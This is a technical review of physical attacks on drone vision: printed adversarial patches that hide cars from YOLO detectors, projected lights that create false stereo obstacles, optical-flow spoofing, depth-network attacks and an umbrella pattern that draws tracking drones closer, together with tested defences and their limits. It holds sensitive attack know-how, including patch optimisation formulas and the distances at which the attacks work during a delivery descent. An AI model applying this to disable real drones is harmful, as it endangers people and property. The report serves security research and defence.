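An attacker can put a printed patch in view of a drone's downward-facing camera without using a second aircraft. The patch can lie on a car's roof or on the ground beside the car, where a descending drone will see it. It is meant to push the detector's score for the car below the threshold, so that the drone misses the obstacle. Most published experiments hide vehicles, often with aerial surveillance in mind, so applying their results to delivery drones takes some care.

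Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared several ways of placing such patches. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that finds all the objects in an image in one pass. They had trained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 25,000 small aerial images of cars. The attack is white-box, so it shows what someone with full knowledge of the detector could do.

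### Lowering the highest score

For each candidate box, YOLOv3 outputs an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. If this score is too low, the software discards the box whatever its label, so the attack only has to work on this one number. Woo and Lee looked for the patch *P* that minimises

$$L(P)=\max S(P)+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

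where *S* is the set of all objectness scores in an image that contains the patch. The maximum matters because a car usually has several overlapping candidate boxes. Suppose three of them score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Removing only the first box achieves nothing, because the software then keeps the second. An attack on the maximum lowers whichever score is highest at each step, and once the highest is below 0.5, the others must be too.

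The remaining terms make the pattern printable. NPS, the non-printability score, sums the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. TV, total variation, sums the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a smooth pattern. The weights *δ* and *γ* set how much each term counts.

Smoothing strongly affected how well the patches worked. For patches around the car, objectness fell by an average of 33% without smoothing, about 80% with moderate smoothing, and 47% with so much smoothing that the patch became almost one colour. The poor result without smoothing is odd, because these tests were digital and the patches did not have to be printed. It probably happened because the software shrinks the patch to the size it would have in an aerial image, which averages out the finest detail.

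### Three placements and two ways of measuring them

The ON patch is a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The OFF patch is three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around three sides of the car. OFF-Side uses only the two strips along the car's sides. OFF and OFF-Side don't touch the car, and work by changing its surroundings, which the detector also uses to recognise it.

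In digital tests, Woo and Lee could run the detector on the same image with and without the patch. They measured the average objectness reduction rate, which is the mean over all detected cars of

$$\frac{s-\hat{s}}{s}$$

where *s* is the score before the attack and *ŝ* the score after it. If one car drops from 0.9 to 0.09 and another from 0.6 to 0.3, the reductions are 90% and 50%, and the average is 70%.

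Outdoors, the light and the camera's position change between videos, so frames with the patch can't be matched exactly to frames without it. The objectness score ratio is therefore the average score across all frames with the patch divided by the average across all frames without it. A lower ratio means a stronger attack, and a ratio of 0.25 corresponds roughly to a 75% reduction in the score.

The digital results for a street scene use mean average precision, a standard overall score that falls when the detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there.

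| Placement | Objectness reduction, computed patch | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Mean average precision, computed patch | Mean average precision, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 56.2% | – |
| ON | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| OFF | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| OFF-Side | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

OFF reduced objectness most, by 85.51%, and Woo and Lee call it the most effective placement in the digital tests. But ON reduced mean average precision slightly more, so the ranking depends on the measure. Covering part of the roof with random colour patterns was also enough to cut precision from 56% to 20%.

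The choice of measure also affects the conclusion about weather. Woo and Lee added artificial rain, fog, snow and brightness changes while computing the patch, and concluded from the objectness figures that this did not help. Their precision figures suggest that it did, because the patch computed with weather left the detector with lower precision in all six comparisons (three placements, each tested with and without weather in the images).

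### Why the best digital patch did worse outdoors

For the outdoor street scene, Woo and Lee report ratios between 0.197 and 0.343 for ON, and between 0.429 and 0.748 for OFF. Their table cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and all its ratios and video frame counts match those published in that paper. The outdoor results therefore come from older patches than the 85.51% does. The same reversal appears within the 2021 study alone, where OFF did better than ON digitally, by 81% to 71%, but worse outdoors.

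Du and colleagues filmed the street from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had three cars of their own to put patches on. The fairest comparison is between the two cars that they filmed in both places while parked in sunlight:

| Car | ON, street, 40 m | OFF, street, 40 m | ON, car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 | 0.509 |
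| White | 0.285 | 0.748 | 0.746 |

On the street, the ON patch kept practically all of its digital effect, since these ratios correspond to reductions of 72% to 75%. The OFF patch's reduction fell from 81% to 57% on one car and 25% on the other. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to visibility. A sheet on the roof keeps the same position relative to the car in every frame. The strips' effect depends on how they line up with the car, so a change of viewpoint, a small placement error or something covering part of a strip can weaken it. The strips are also only 20 centimetres wide, so a distant camera records them with very few pixels. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately, and the outdoor evidence on OFF comes from two parked cars in one kind of light.

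These ratios do not directly show whether the detector missed the car. If the detector gives a car a score of 0.9 without a patch and the threshold is 0.5, the ratio has to fall below about 0.56 for the average score to drop below the threshold. The ON patches on the street easily met this condition, but the white car's OFF patch did not. Neither did its ON patch in the car park, where the average score would still be about 0.67.

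Another weakness of the drone results from the car park is that Du and colleagues give no outdoor results for a printed random pattern. In the digital version of that scene, a random pattern reduced objectness by 51%. The computed patches, printed and filmed from the drone, reduced it by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one, so it is unclear whether they did any more on these two cars than ordinary coloured paper would have. The patch on the third car, a blue one in the shade, was much more effective, with a ratio of 0.208.

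### What a patch loses as the drone climbs

The illustrative camera from the start of this report has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. From 40 metres, each pixel covers a square of ground 4 centimetres across. If a patch has alternating black and white stripes 2 centimetres wide, every pixel takes in equal amounts of black and white and records the same grey, so the pattern disappears from the image. From 10 metres, a pixel covers 1 centimetre, so each stripe is two pixels wide and the contrast returns.

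The same arithmetic applies to the whole ON patch, which Du and colleagues designed as an image of 200 by 160 pixels:

| Height | Ground covered by one pixel | Size of the ON patch in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 6 cm | 20 × 14 pixels |
| 40 m | 4 cm | 30 × 21 pixels |
| 4 m | 4 mm | about 300 × 210 pixels |

At 40 metres, the camera records the patch with about 2% of the pixels in the original design, and at 60 metres with less than 1%. Doubling the height cuts the pixel count to a quarter. Detectors often shrink the image before processing it, which removes more detail. If the software reduces an image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the patch at 40 metres measures only 10 by 7 pixels.

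Amazon's MK30 begins its vertical descent at about 43 metres and releases the parcel at 4 metres, so the street test corresponds to the very top of the descent. As the drone descends, its camera sees the patch in more detail, which should help the attacker. But the pattern also grows about tenfold in the image, and a pattern that misleads the network at one size may not do so at another. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, which proposes a single patch for objects of different sizes, calls this inconsistency a common weakness of existing attacks. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* adds that at very short range the camera may capture only part of the patch.

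Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, excluded every object that filled less than 0.1% of the image, so that each remaining object had room for a patch. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, the smallest remaining object measures about 20 by 20 pixels, and a patch covering a fifth of it measures about 9 by 9. High success rates on drone images therefore apply to the larger objects in them.

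Of the physical tests, CSET's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) gives the most reason to doubt the threat from printed patches. The report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested patches in a desert scene against detectors trained on overhead images. The attacks were far harder to carry out than under the conditions used in earlier studies, and the report suggests that the real-world threat "may be overstated".

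This result makes the successes on the street look less general, though it does not contradict them. Du and colleagues computed their patches from photographs of the test sites, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park, and they had the detector's parameters. An attacker who knows the delivery address might be able to prepare for the background in the same way. For an attack in an unfamiliar place against an unknown detector, the desert tests are probably the better guide, although neither study used a delivery drone's camera.

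### Patches made for drone images, with quieter colours

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, argue that satellite-style images represent a drone's view poorly, because a drone's distance and camera angle vary much more. They used VisDrone, a public collection of over 10,000 drone images of varied scenes. They applied their patches only digitally, pasting them over objects in these images.

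With a patch covering 30% of each object's bounding box, the average precision of a small version of the detector YOLOv5 fell from 0.87 to 0.27 for cars and from 0.68 to 0.03 for people. Random patterns of the same size lowered it to 0.70 for cars and 0.53 for people. For people, covering part of the object therefore accounts for a little under a quarter of the drop, and the computed pattern accounts for the rest. Reducing the patch from 30% of the box to 20% also cut the share of cars hidden from the detector from 78% to 41%.

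Adversarial patches tend to be garish, so passers-by or software that looks for patches could notice them. Shrestha and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalises strong colours. It measures how widely the colours vary along a red-green and a yellow-blue scale, and how far their average is from grey. The resulting patches still worked, but the study did not test whether people noticed them less, or how much the muted colours weakened the attack. Even a muted abstract pattern is an unusual sight on a car roof, so "natural-looking" would overstate the result.

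An attacker without access to the drone's network also depends on a patch computed on one network working on another. Shrestha and colleagues computed a patch for cars on the small YOLOv5, where it hid 78% of them. It hid 76% when they had trained the same network from a different starting point, and 69% and 79% on two versions of the much larger YOLOv5. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) found that patches worked well on the version of YOLOv5 they were computed for, but transferred only to a limited extent to the others. Both studies tested only one family of detectors, so neither shows what would happen with an unrelated network such as Amazon's.

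### Repainting the object under the patch

Pathak and colleagues designed a defence that cleans the image before the detector receives it. They first tested patches on seven detectors small enough for a drone to carry, using vehicles from VisDrone and covering 20% of each vehicle's box. Even plain grey patches hid an average of 53% of the vehicles that the detectors had found before, compared with 84% for the computed patches. From the air a vehicle is so small that covering a fifth of it often removes the detail needed to detect it.

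Blanking out a suspicious area would only replace a computed patch with a grey one, so the defence by Pathak and colleagues uses a small network to fill in the missing part of the vehicle. They trained it to reconstruct images of vehicles they had covered with photographs of ordinary textures. The training used no adversarial patches or information about the detector, so the operator can change the detector without retraining the defence. The defence added only about 4% to the processing time.

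| Patch on the vehicle | Average precision without defence (seven detectors) | Vehicles hidden, no defence | Vehicles hidden, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54–0.61 | – | – |
| Plain grey | 0.20–0.33 | 53% | about 46% |
| Random pattern | 0.19–0.31 | 55% | about 43% |
| Computed | 0.04–0.20 | 84% | 59% |

Of every 100 vehicles that the detectors found before the attack, they still found about 16 under attack without the defence and about 41 with it. The defence helped and took little computation, but most of the vehicles remained hidden. A computed patch was still more effective against a defended detector than a grey patch was against an undefended one.

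Pathak and colleagues computed the patches against the detectors alone and added the cleaning network afterwards, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the network would include it in the optimisation and look for a pattern that survives the cleaning. Pathak and colleagues expect patterns unlike their training textures to get through. The defence also assumes that the patch lies on the object, so it offers no obvious protection against strips on the ground beside a car.

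Their physical test used toy cars at a scale of 1:50, with a camera 1 to 6 feet above them, equivalent to real heights of 50 to 300 feet. In the example they show, a printed patch hides a toy car and the defence makes the car detectable again. This shows that the defence can work on a photographed patch, but not how often it would.

### Training the detector to recognise patches

Gu and colleagues' system, Ad_YOLO+, leaves the image unchanged. They trained a large version of YOLOv5 on a mixture of ordinary photographs and drone images with patches pasted over the objects, and added "patch" to the classes it detects. It is meant to report both the patch and the object beneath it. Even if the detector missed the object, a reported patch in the drop zone could be reason enough for a drone to abandon the delivery, an advantage the researchers do not discuss.

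Ad_YOLO+ was tested in AirSim, a simulator that produces realistic camera images, on the task of following a car. In each frame, the attack software found the car and pasted a patch over 30% of its bounding box. With an ordinary small YOLOv5 as the detector, this made the tracking controller lose the car. Under attack, average precision for the car was 8.76% with the ordinary detector and 71.44% with Ad_YOLO+. The nearest figure for performance without an attack is 85.4% accuracy on everyday photographs, but it comes from a different test, so comparing it with 71.44% does not show how much the attack still reduced performance.

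The comparison with the ordinary detector probably overstates the advantage of Ad_YOLO+, because Ad_YOLO+ is built on the largest YOLOv5 and the ordinary detector was one of the smaller ones. The patches also transferred poorly between model sizes, so some of the difference may come from a mismatch between patch and network.

Gu and colleagues call the attack "adaptive" because the patch changes its position and size to follow the car. They do not describe a patch computed against Ad_YOLO+ itself. So neither this defence nor the one by Pathak and colleagues has been tested against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get round it.

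Even without such an attacker, Ad_YOLO+ was considerably less accurate when the patch covered half of the target, and it failed to detect some patches that the researchers had computed from other image collections. They describe part of its performance as "provable" robustness, but a true guarantee for patches of a given size would not depend on the images used to make the patch. Ad_YOLO+ also ran at 18 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, and a drone's computer would probably be slower.

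### From a car roof to a person or a cable

The car experiments show that a printed pattern can hide a large object from an overhead camera, at least when the attacker knows the detector and the scene. This matters for a drone descending over a driveway. But a car is unusually easy to hide because it is rigid and its roof is a large, flat surface facing the camera.

Seen from above, a person's head and shoulders measure perhaps 50 by 30 centimetres. From 40 metres, the illustrative camera records this area as about 12 by 7 pixels, so a patch covering 30% of it would have fewer than 30 pixels. Near the drop height, the camera would record plenty of pixels, but clothing folds and people move. In digital tests, the patches of Shrestha and colleagues nearly eliminated the detection of people, which shows that the networks are vulnerable in principle. Du and colleagues mention an earlier attack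 that used printed cardboard to hide people from a camera at ground level. Together, these results make it plausible that a printed patch could hide a person from a drone's camera, but none of them comes from a test on a person below a drone.

Someone can wear a pattern to hide themselves, but an attacker who wants the drone to overlook another person cannot easily put a patch on them. Putting the patch nearby would correspond to the OFF placement, which did worse in outdoor tests on cars.

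To hide someone during a descent, the patch also has to keep working throughout, whereas a short run of wrong frames is enough to turn a drone that flies by a network's steering output. The MK30's vertical descent lasts 27 seconds, or 270 frames if the software processes ten a second. A patch that hid a person in 95% of them would still leave about 13 in which the detector found the person. Whether one such detection would stop the delivery depends on Amazon's rule, which is not public. Software that ignores isolated detections to avoid false alarms would make the attacker's task easier.

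A patch also leaves the shape of a person or car unchanged, so a separate depth check, like the one in Ghazanfari and Wei's drop-zone system, could still reveal them. A strongly patterned sheet may even help stereo matching, which has trouble with plain surfaces. None of the experiments with patches on cars or people included a depth check.

The results for cars hardly apply to cables. A cable 1 centimetre thick is a quarter of a pixel wide from 40 metres and two or three pixels wide from 4 metres, so it has no room for a pattern. A printed sheet hung from it would make it easier to see. None of these studies tested a way to hide a wire. Amazon's 2019 design used separate computer-vision techniques for wires, and an attack that lowers a detector's objectness score for cars would not necessarily affect those techniques. The greater danger is that the drone misses a cable without any attack.

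## Projected light that creates false obstacles and false motion

Measuring depth might reveal a car that a printed patch has hidden from the detector, but light can distort depth measurements too. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two bright lights into the paired cameras that many drones use to measure distance. The software detected an obstacle in empty air, and a consumer drone braked for it. The attacker needs no access to the drone or knowledge of its software, but the lights worked only over short distances.

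### How a wrong match changes the distance

The stereo-distance formula given earlier follows from similar triangles. Suppose two cameras face forward, the right one a distance *b* from the left one, and both have a focal length of *f* pixels. A point lies at a distance *z* ahead and *x* to the right of the left camera. It appears *fx*/*z* pixels from the centre of the left image and *f*(*x* − *b*)/*z* pixels from the centre of the right image. If these two positions are *p*ₗ and *p*ᵣ, subtracting one from the other removes *x*:

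$$p_l-p_r=\frac{fb}{z}\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{fb}{p_l-p_r}$$

With *f* = 700 pixels and *b* = 0.12 metres, a 10-pixel difference gives a distance of 8.4 metres, and a 100-pixel difference gives 0.84 metres. A negative difference would put the point behind the cameras, so it cannot be a real object.

The formula gives the right distance only if both positions belong to the same point. The software pairs positions by matching similar patches in the two images. Zhou and colleagues used light to cause wrong pairings in two ways.

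The first is unequal glare. Suppose two lights stand 8.4 metres from the drone, so that each one's position should differ by 10 pixels between the left and right images. If one light looks brighter in the left image and the other looks brighter in the right, the software may mistake the two bright spots for one object. If those spots are 100 pixels apart, it computes a distance of 0.84 metres and places a false obstacle right in front of the drone.

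A wrong pairing can also make the difference too small. At 5 pixels, the lights would appear 16.8 metres away, twice their true distance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a real obstacle this way, but they did not test this in their flights.

The second way uses lens flare. A bright light reflects between the glass surfaces inside a lens and leaves faint extra spots in the image. Coatings suppress most of them, but in these experiments a green spot remained, as far from the image centre as the light but on the opposite side. One light should not create a false obstacle this way. If the light appears 55 pixels right of centre in the left image and 45 pixels right of centre in the right image, its flare spots lie 55 and 45 pixels left of centre. Subtracting the spot's position in the right image from its position in the left gives −10, which is impossible for a real object.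 With two lights, the software can pair a flare spot from one light with a flare spot from the other, and the difference can be large and positive.

Both effects can occur without a neural network. Zhou and colleagues first inserted bright patches into image pairs and misled two classic matching algorithms, which compare small blocks of pixels without learning. They then tested three neural networks that estimate depth from stereo images. Inserted patches that imitated unequal glare produced a false obstacle at close range in all three. Photographs of real lights did the same in two of them, but the third, AANet, removed the flare spots from its depth map.

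These projected lights may cause any method that pairs points between two images to pair the wrong ones. They are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, because nobody computes them to make a particular network fail. The attack therefore doesn't depend on transfer from one network to another.

### How far away the lights worked

Zhou and colleagues tested two commercial stereo cameras made for robots and drones, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415. On the RealSense, lights 10 metres away created a false obstacle about half a metre from the camera. On the ZED, by day, lights created false depth from up to 11 metres away, but not from 12 metres or more. Flare spots alone caused false depth at the shortest and longest distances, and both effects worked between 3 and 8 metres.

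The drone they tested was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a consumer quadcopter that shows its pilot the distance to obstacles in steps of half a metre. It starts to avoid an obstacle when the reading falls below 6 metres. The researchers had no access to its images, so they recorded these readings:

| Distance from drone to lights | Lowest and highest reading at night | Lowest and highest reading by day |
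|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.5–16 m | 1–3 m |
| 6 m | 0.5–16 m | 1–11 m |
| 8 m | 0.5–16 m | 1–14 m |
| 10 m | 1.5–10.5 m | no false reading |
| 13 m | 1.5–16 m | no false reading |
| 14 m | 10.5–14 m | no false reading |
| 15 m | 16 m | no false reading |

The paper's headline range of 15 metres at night comes from the bottom row, where the drone reported an obstacle at 16 metres. This false obstacle was only a metre from the lights' actual position and too far away to trigger avoidance. The range at which the lights could make the drone react was 13 metres.

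The paper gives the maximum daytime range as 8 metres in some places and 7 in others. Daytime here means a light level of 4,000 lux, typical of a dull, overcast sky, whereas direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attack may fail above 4,000 lux because the camera shortens its exposure and the lights stand out less. The range could therefore be much shorter than 7 metres on a sunny afternoon.

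The wide spread of readings also limits what an attacker can do. At night, the unequal-glare arrangement was fairly predictable, producing readings of 0.5 to 1 metre at every distance up to 8 metres. The arrangement meant to pair flare spots matched the geometry only up to 3 metres. From 4 metres, the drone reported an obstacle at 10.5 metres or more, where the calculation predicted one at 1 metre. Beyond 8 metres, the only arrangement that worked was a third one, in which both lights reached both cameras, and its readings varied the most. An attacker at that distance might make the drone brake, but could hardly choose where the false obstacle appeared.

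Zhou and colleagues tried each arrangement three times at each distance. The table therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it would.

### Braking and drifting

Zhou and colleagues studied how an autopilot reacts to false obstacles by connecting ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program, to the AirSim simulator and writing false distances into the data passing between them. A false obstacle ahead and to the right made the simulated drone drift left. They also describe pushing the drone backwards with a false obstacle inside its avoidance distance, and rocking it back and forth with one that appeared and disappeared. The simulation tested the avoidance software in a closed loop, but it involved no light or image matching. The researchers could make the false distances as steady and exact as they wished, which they did not achieve with real lights. Their claim of "fine-grained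 trajectory manipulation" rests on this simulation.

In the first real flight test, a pilot flew the Phantom forward in its normal mode, where obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. With the lights 7 metres away in daytime, the drone reported a false obstacle within a metre, stopped and no longer responded to forward throttle. In the second test, the drone was following a person in a mode that steers around obstacles automatically. About 7 metres from the lights, it drifted in another direction, and small movements of the lights made it shake from side to side. The abstract mentions drift "across a long distance", but the paper doesn't report how far the drone drifted.

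Rain, snow and a 20 mph wind did not stop the attack in tests where the drone flew at 1 metre per second, 2 to 3 metres above the ground. Flying faster and higher could stop it, because the attacker has to keep the lights on the cameras as the drone moves.

These flights show that light can change a drone's path, but not that it can steer a drone to a chosen place. Yan told MSUToday (2022), Michigan State University's news site, that with an Amazon delivery drone "your packages would be effectively seized by the attacker". The tests do not support this, because the Phantom had a pilot or a person to follow, whereas a delivery drone flies to a set destination. The article also gives the range as "dozens of yards", although even the headline figure of 15 metres is only about 16 yards.

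### Moving the ground under a hovering drone

A false obstacle makes a drone move away, but light projected on the ground can make the drone follow the light. Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) used this effect in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* against the downward camera that holds a hovering drone in place.

Such a camera measures optical flow, the apparent movement of the scene from one image to the next. Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, explains the usual method. The software first picks corners, small areas where the brightness changes sharply in two directions, because these are easy to find again. It then estimates how far each corner has moved with the Lucas-Kanade method, which assumes that a moving point keeps its brightness:

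$$I_x u+I_y v=-I_t$$

Here *u* and *v* are the movement to the right and downwards in pixels. *I*ₓ and *I*ᵧ are how quickly the brightness changes in those directions, and *I*ₜ is the change in brightness at the same pixel since the last image. If the brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel towards the right and does not vary vertically, a pixel that has become 0.2 darker since the last image shows that the pattern has moved 2 pixels to the right. A single pixel usually gives one equation for two unknowns, so the software combines the pixels around each corner and finds the movement that fits them best.

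The software treats the ground as fixed. If all the corners it tracks come from a projected pattern, and the pattern moves 20 centimetres east, the software calculates a false position 20 centimetres west of the true one. It then flies the drone 20 centimetres east to correct the apparent drift, so the drone follows the light.

In practice, the software also tracks corners on the real ground. If it tracks 50 corners and 20 of them come from the projected light, the average movement is only 8 centimetres. The attacker therefore needs bright, sharp patterns with many corners. Projecting these is harder over gravel or patchy grass than over a plain floor.

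Davidson and colleagues measured this in simulation and then misled two real consumer-grade drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack reached at most 3 metres, indoors, and worked in a position-hold mode.

As a defence, Davidson and colleagues replaced the average with RANSAC, a method that finds the movement on which the most corners agree and ignores the rest. In the example with 20 moving corners and 30 still ones, RANSAC would give no movement. If the numbers were reversed, with 30 corners belonging to the light, it would give the full 20 centimetres, whereas averaging would give 12. RANSAC therefore protects the drone only while the largest group of agreeing corners is on the real ground. Davidson and colleagues also proposed a weighted version, which they describe as more robust.

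A drone that also uses GPS has another check, because its GPS position would change while the camera data indicated that it had returned to its place. How much this helps depends on how much weight the navigation filter gives each source.

### Which defences anyone has tested

Zhou and colleagues discuss six defences against false obstacles but report tests of only two:

| Defence | Tested against the lights? | Result or expected limit |
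|---|---|---|
| Combining stereo with a projected infrared pattern | Yes, on the RealSense | The false obstacle remained in every test |
| Polarising film on the lens | Yes | Reduced glare from the sun, but not the attacker's light or its flare |
| Lens hood | No | Blocks only lights outside the camera's view, and narrows that view |
| Detecting overexposed pixels | No | Could flag the glare, but natural light can also overexpose pixels |
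| Networks trained to resist attacks | No | Existing methods deal with other kinds of image change |
| Adding lidar or radar | No | Could contradict the false obstacle |

The infrared test is the most informative because it was meant to show the benefit of a second source of depth. The RealSense projects an infrared pattern onto the scene and calculates depth from how surfaces distort it. Zhou and colleagues think the attacker's light washed out the pattern, so both sources probably failed for the same reason. Lidar and radar are more promising because they measure distance differently, but the false obstacle could still stop the drone under a rule that counts an obstacle if either source detects one, like the rule in Ghazanfari and Wei's drop-zone map.

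The *MSUToday* article presents lens hoods and new avoidance software as ways to stop the attack, and Yan did not expect them to be very hard to develop. The paper gives less reason for optimism, since a hood does not block glare from lights within the camera's view. According to the article, the team was also working with the drone's manufacturer on a defence.

Software could also check whether an obstacle behaves plausibly over time. At 1 metre per second and ten images a second, a drone moves 10 centimetres between images, so a stationary object ahead should not jump from 8 metres away to half a metre away in that time. But a bird or a thrown ball can appear suddenly, so a drone that ignored every sudden obstacle would be less safe. Sharifi and colleagues add that natural lens flare, shadows and changing light often resemble an attack and cause false alarms in visual defences, so a drone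 that abandoned its delivery whenever it detected glare would fail to complete some deliveries on sunny days even without an attack.

### Light and depth estimated by a network

Some newer systems, including Ghazanfari and Wei's drop-zone checker, use a neural network to estimate depth from a single image. The network relies on learned cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. Recent attacks with light disturb these cues instead of causing mismatches between paired images.

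Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected coloured patterns onto objects to make them disappear from the depth map. They searched for the light pattern *δ* that minimised

$$\sum_{(w,h)\in R}\Big|\,d^{\text{est}}_{w,h}(\delta)-d^{\text{tgt}}_{w,h}\Big|$$

where *R* is the area of the image showing the object's surface, *d*ᵉˢᵗ is the depth that the network estimates under the light, and *d*ᵗᵍᵗ is the depth map of the same scene without the object. Instead of simulating the light, they projected each candidate pattern, photographed the result and passed the photograph to the network. The best patterns guided the next round. This matters because a pattern optimised in simulation worked much less well when they projected it onto the real object.

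They tested the method on an indoor scene at one-twelfth scale. The newest network they attacked was a small version of Depth Anything v2. They scored an object's presence in the depth map from 0 (vanished) to 1 (fully shown), and the attack reduced the score to 0.312. A locker appeared as far away as the wall behind it, except at its edges.

In a garden, such a result would mean that the drone missed an obstacle, but the method suits a fixed scene much better than a descending drone. The search against Depth Anything v2 ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or about 54,000 projections, each followed by a photograph and a depth estimate. The attacker needs the network's depth maps, though not its parameters, and Amazon's drones do not share those maps. The pattern was also clearly visible, and sunlight would weaken it because a projector can only brighten a surface.

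An attacker could also alter the camera and rely on existing light. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, designed small scratches for a lens or its protective cover that turn headlights and bright reflections into streaks across the image. On recorded road scenes, the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. At those extremes, a car 20 metres away would seem to be at 13.6 or 27.2 metres. The attacker need not be present during the trip, so projector range doesn't matter, but someone must first scratch the camera unnoticed. Preventing this attack on a delivery drone therefore depends mainly on security and inspection at the depot.

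Printed patterns can disturb depth estimates too. *DepthVanish* (2025) introduced patches against stereo networks. The patches also disturbed the depth readings of a RealSense camera, but in the network tests, printed patches caused smaller errors than digital ones. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a camouflage texture against stereo networks for cars. A depth check therefore offers less protection against a patch that is also designed to mislead it.

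None of these newer studies flew a drone. The best evidence that light can change a drone's path still comes from the 2016 and 2021 work on consumer drones.

### Out of range in cruise, within range near the ground

Amazon's MK30 cruises no lower than 180 ft (55 metres), more than four times the longest range at which the lights triggered avoidance (13 metres). Even if the lights were at the drone's height, it would be within 13 metres of them for less than a second. It flies 30 times as fast as the drone in the weather tests. An attack that draws a tracking drone closer could bring it within range of the lights, but would not do the same to the MK30.

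The slow vertical descent and climb at the customer's address leave the drone exposed for longer. If the lights were on the ground at the edge of the 5-metre clearance circle, a drone flying at the average speeds in Amazon's flight profile would be within 13 metres of them for about 14 seconds at night, and within 7 metres for about 5 seconds by day. That is long enough to create a false obstacle, which would most likely prevent the delivery. The optical-flow attack is less likely to reach the drone, because even the release height of 4 metres is above the 3 metres at which the attack worked indoors.

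The light also has to enter the right cameras. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the Phantom's forward and backward cameras, which see about 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. If the MK30's downward cameras had a similar view, lights 5 metres from the drop point would be out of view once the drone was below about 9 metres. In some night tests, flare from lights outside the view still produced false obstacles, but by day the attack would probably fail once the lights were out of view. Cameras with a wider view would be exposed for longer, but Amazon has not published the MK30's camera angles.

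## An umbrella pattern that draws a tracking drone closer

The lights that created false obstacles worked only at short range, as do nets and many other ways of stopping a drone. In *FlyTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes some drones fly towards the attacker holding it.

The attack targeted consumer drones that follow and film a chosen person. Delivery drones do not normally follow people, so it does not apply to them directly. It is still relevant because it exploits a simple way of judging distance, from the size of a box in the image, which any drone with a single camera could use.

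### How a following drone keeps its distance

The user draws a box around a person on the controller's screen, and the drone stores that part of the image as a template. In each later image, a network called a single-object tracker searches for the area that best matches the template. The software keeps the candidate box with the highest confidence score.

The controller turns, climbs or descends to keep this box in the centre of the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size as at the start. Keeping the box the same size is the most common way for such drones to control their distance, according to the Irvine researchers. This method needs neither a second camera nor the person's height. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall stands 12 metres from the illustrative camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The box is 142 pixels tall. If the person walks away to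 15 metres, the box shrinks to 113 pixels, and the drone flies forwards until the box is 142 pixels tall again.

A box can also shrink because the tracker has locked onto something smaller, and the controller responds the same way. UC Irvine (2026) explains in a public statement that the drone's software interprets the umbrella pattern as a person moving away, although the person is standing still. Most earlier attacks on trackers made them lose their target, which the user can fix by selecting the person again. In this attack, the tracker keeps producing high-confidence results, and the controller flies the drone closer.

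### How far a smaller box moves the drone

Let *s*ₕ be the person's height, *s*ᵤ the umbrella's width and *d*₀ the distance at which the drone started following. Before the attack, the box is *fs*ₕ/*d*₀ pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. When the attacker opens the umbrella, the box closes around part of the pattern. If *r* is the length of this box divided by the width of the umbrella, the box measures *rfs*ᵤ/*d* pixels when the drone is at distance *d*. The drone moves forwards until the new box is as large as the old one:

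$$\frac{f s_u r}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0}\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\lambda\, r\, d_0\quad\text{with}\quad\lambda=\frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

The focal length cancels out, so the result is the same for any camera. For a person 1.7 metres tall with an umbrella 1.02 metres wide, *λ* is 0.6. If the box covers half the umbrella's width, *r* is 0.5, and a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 3.6 metres. At that distance, the 51-centimetre part of the pattern inside the box measures 142 pixels, the same as the whole person did at 12 metres.

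The researchers define *r* as the box's area divided by the umbrella's visible area, but their proof multiplies a length by *r*, so the formula is correct only if *r* is a ratio of lengths. A box that covers half the umbrella's area and has the same shape is 71% as wide as the umbrella, so the drone in the example would stop at 5.1 metres instead of 3.6. The researchers also write that an *r* of 0.5 halves the tracking distance, but if *r* is an area ratio and the umbrella is as large as the person, halving the distance requires an *r* of 0.25.

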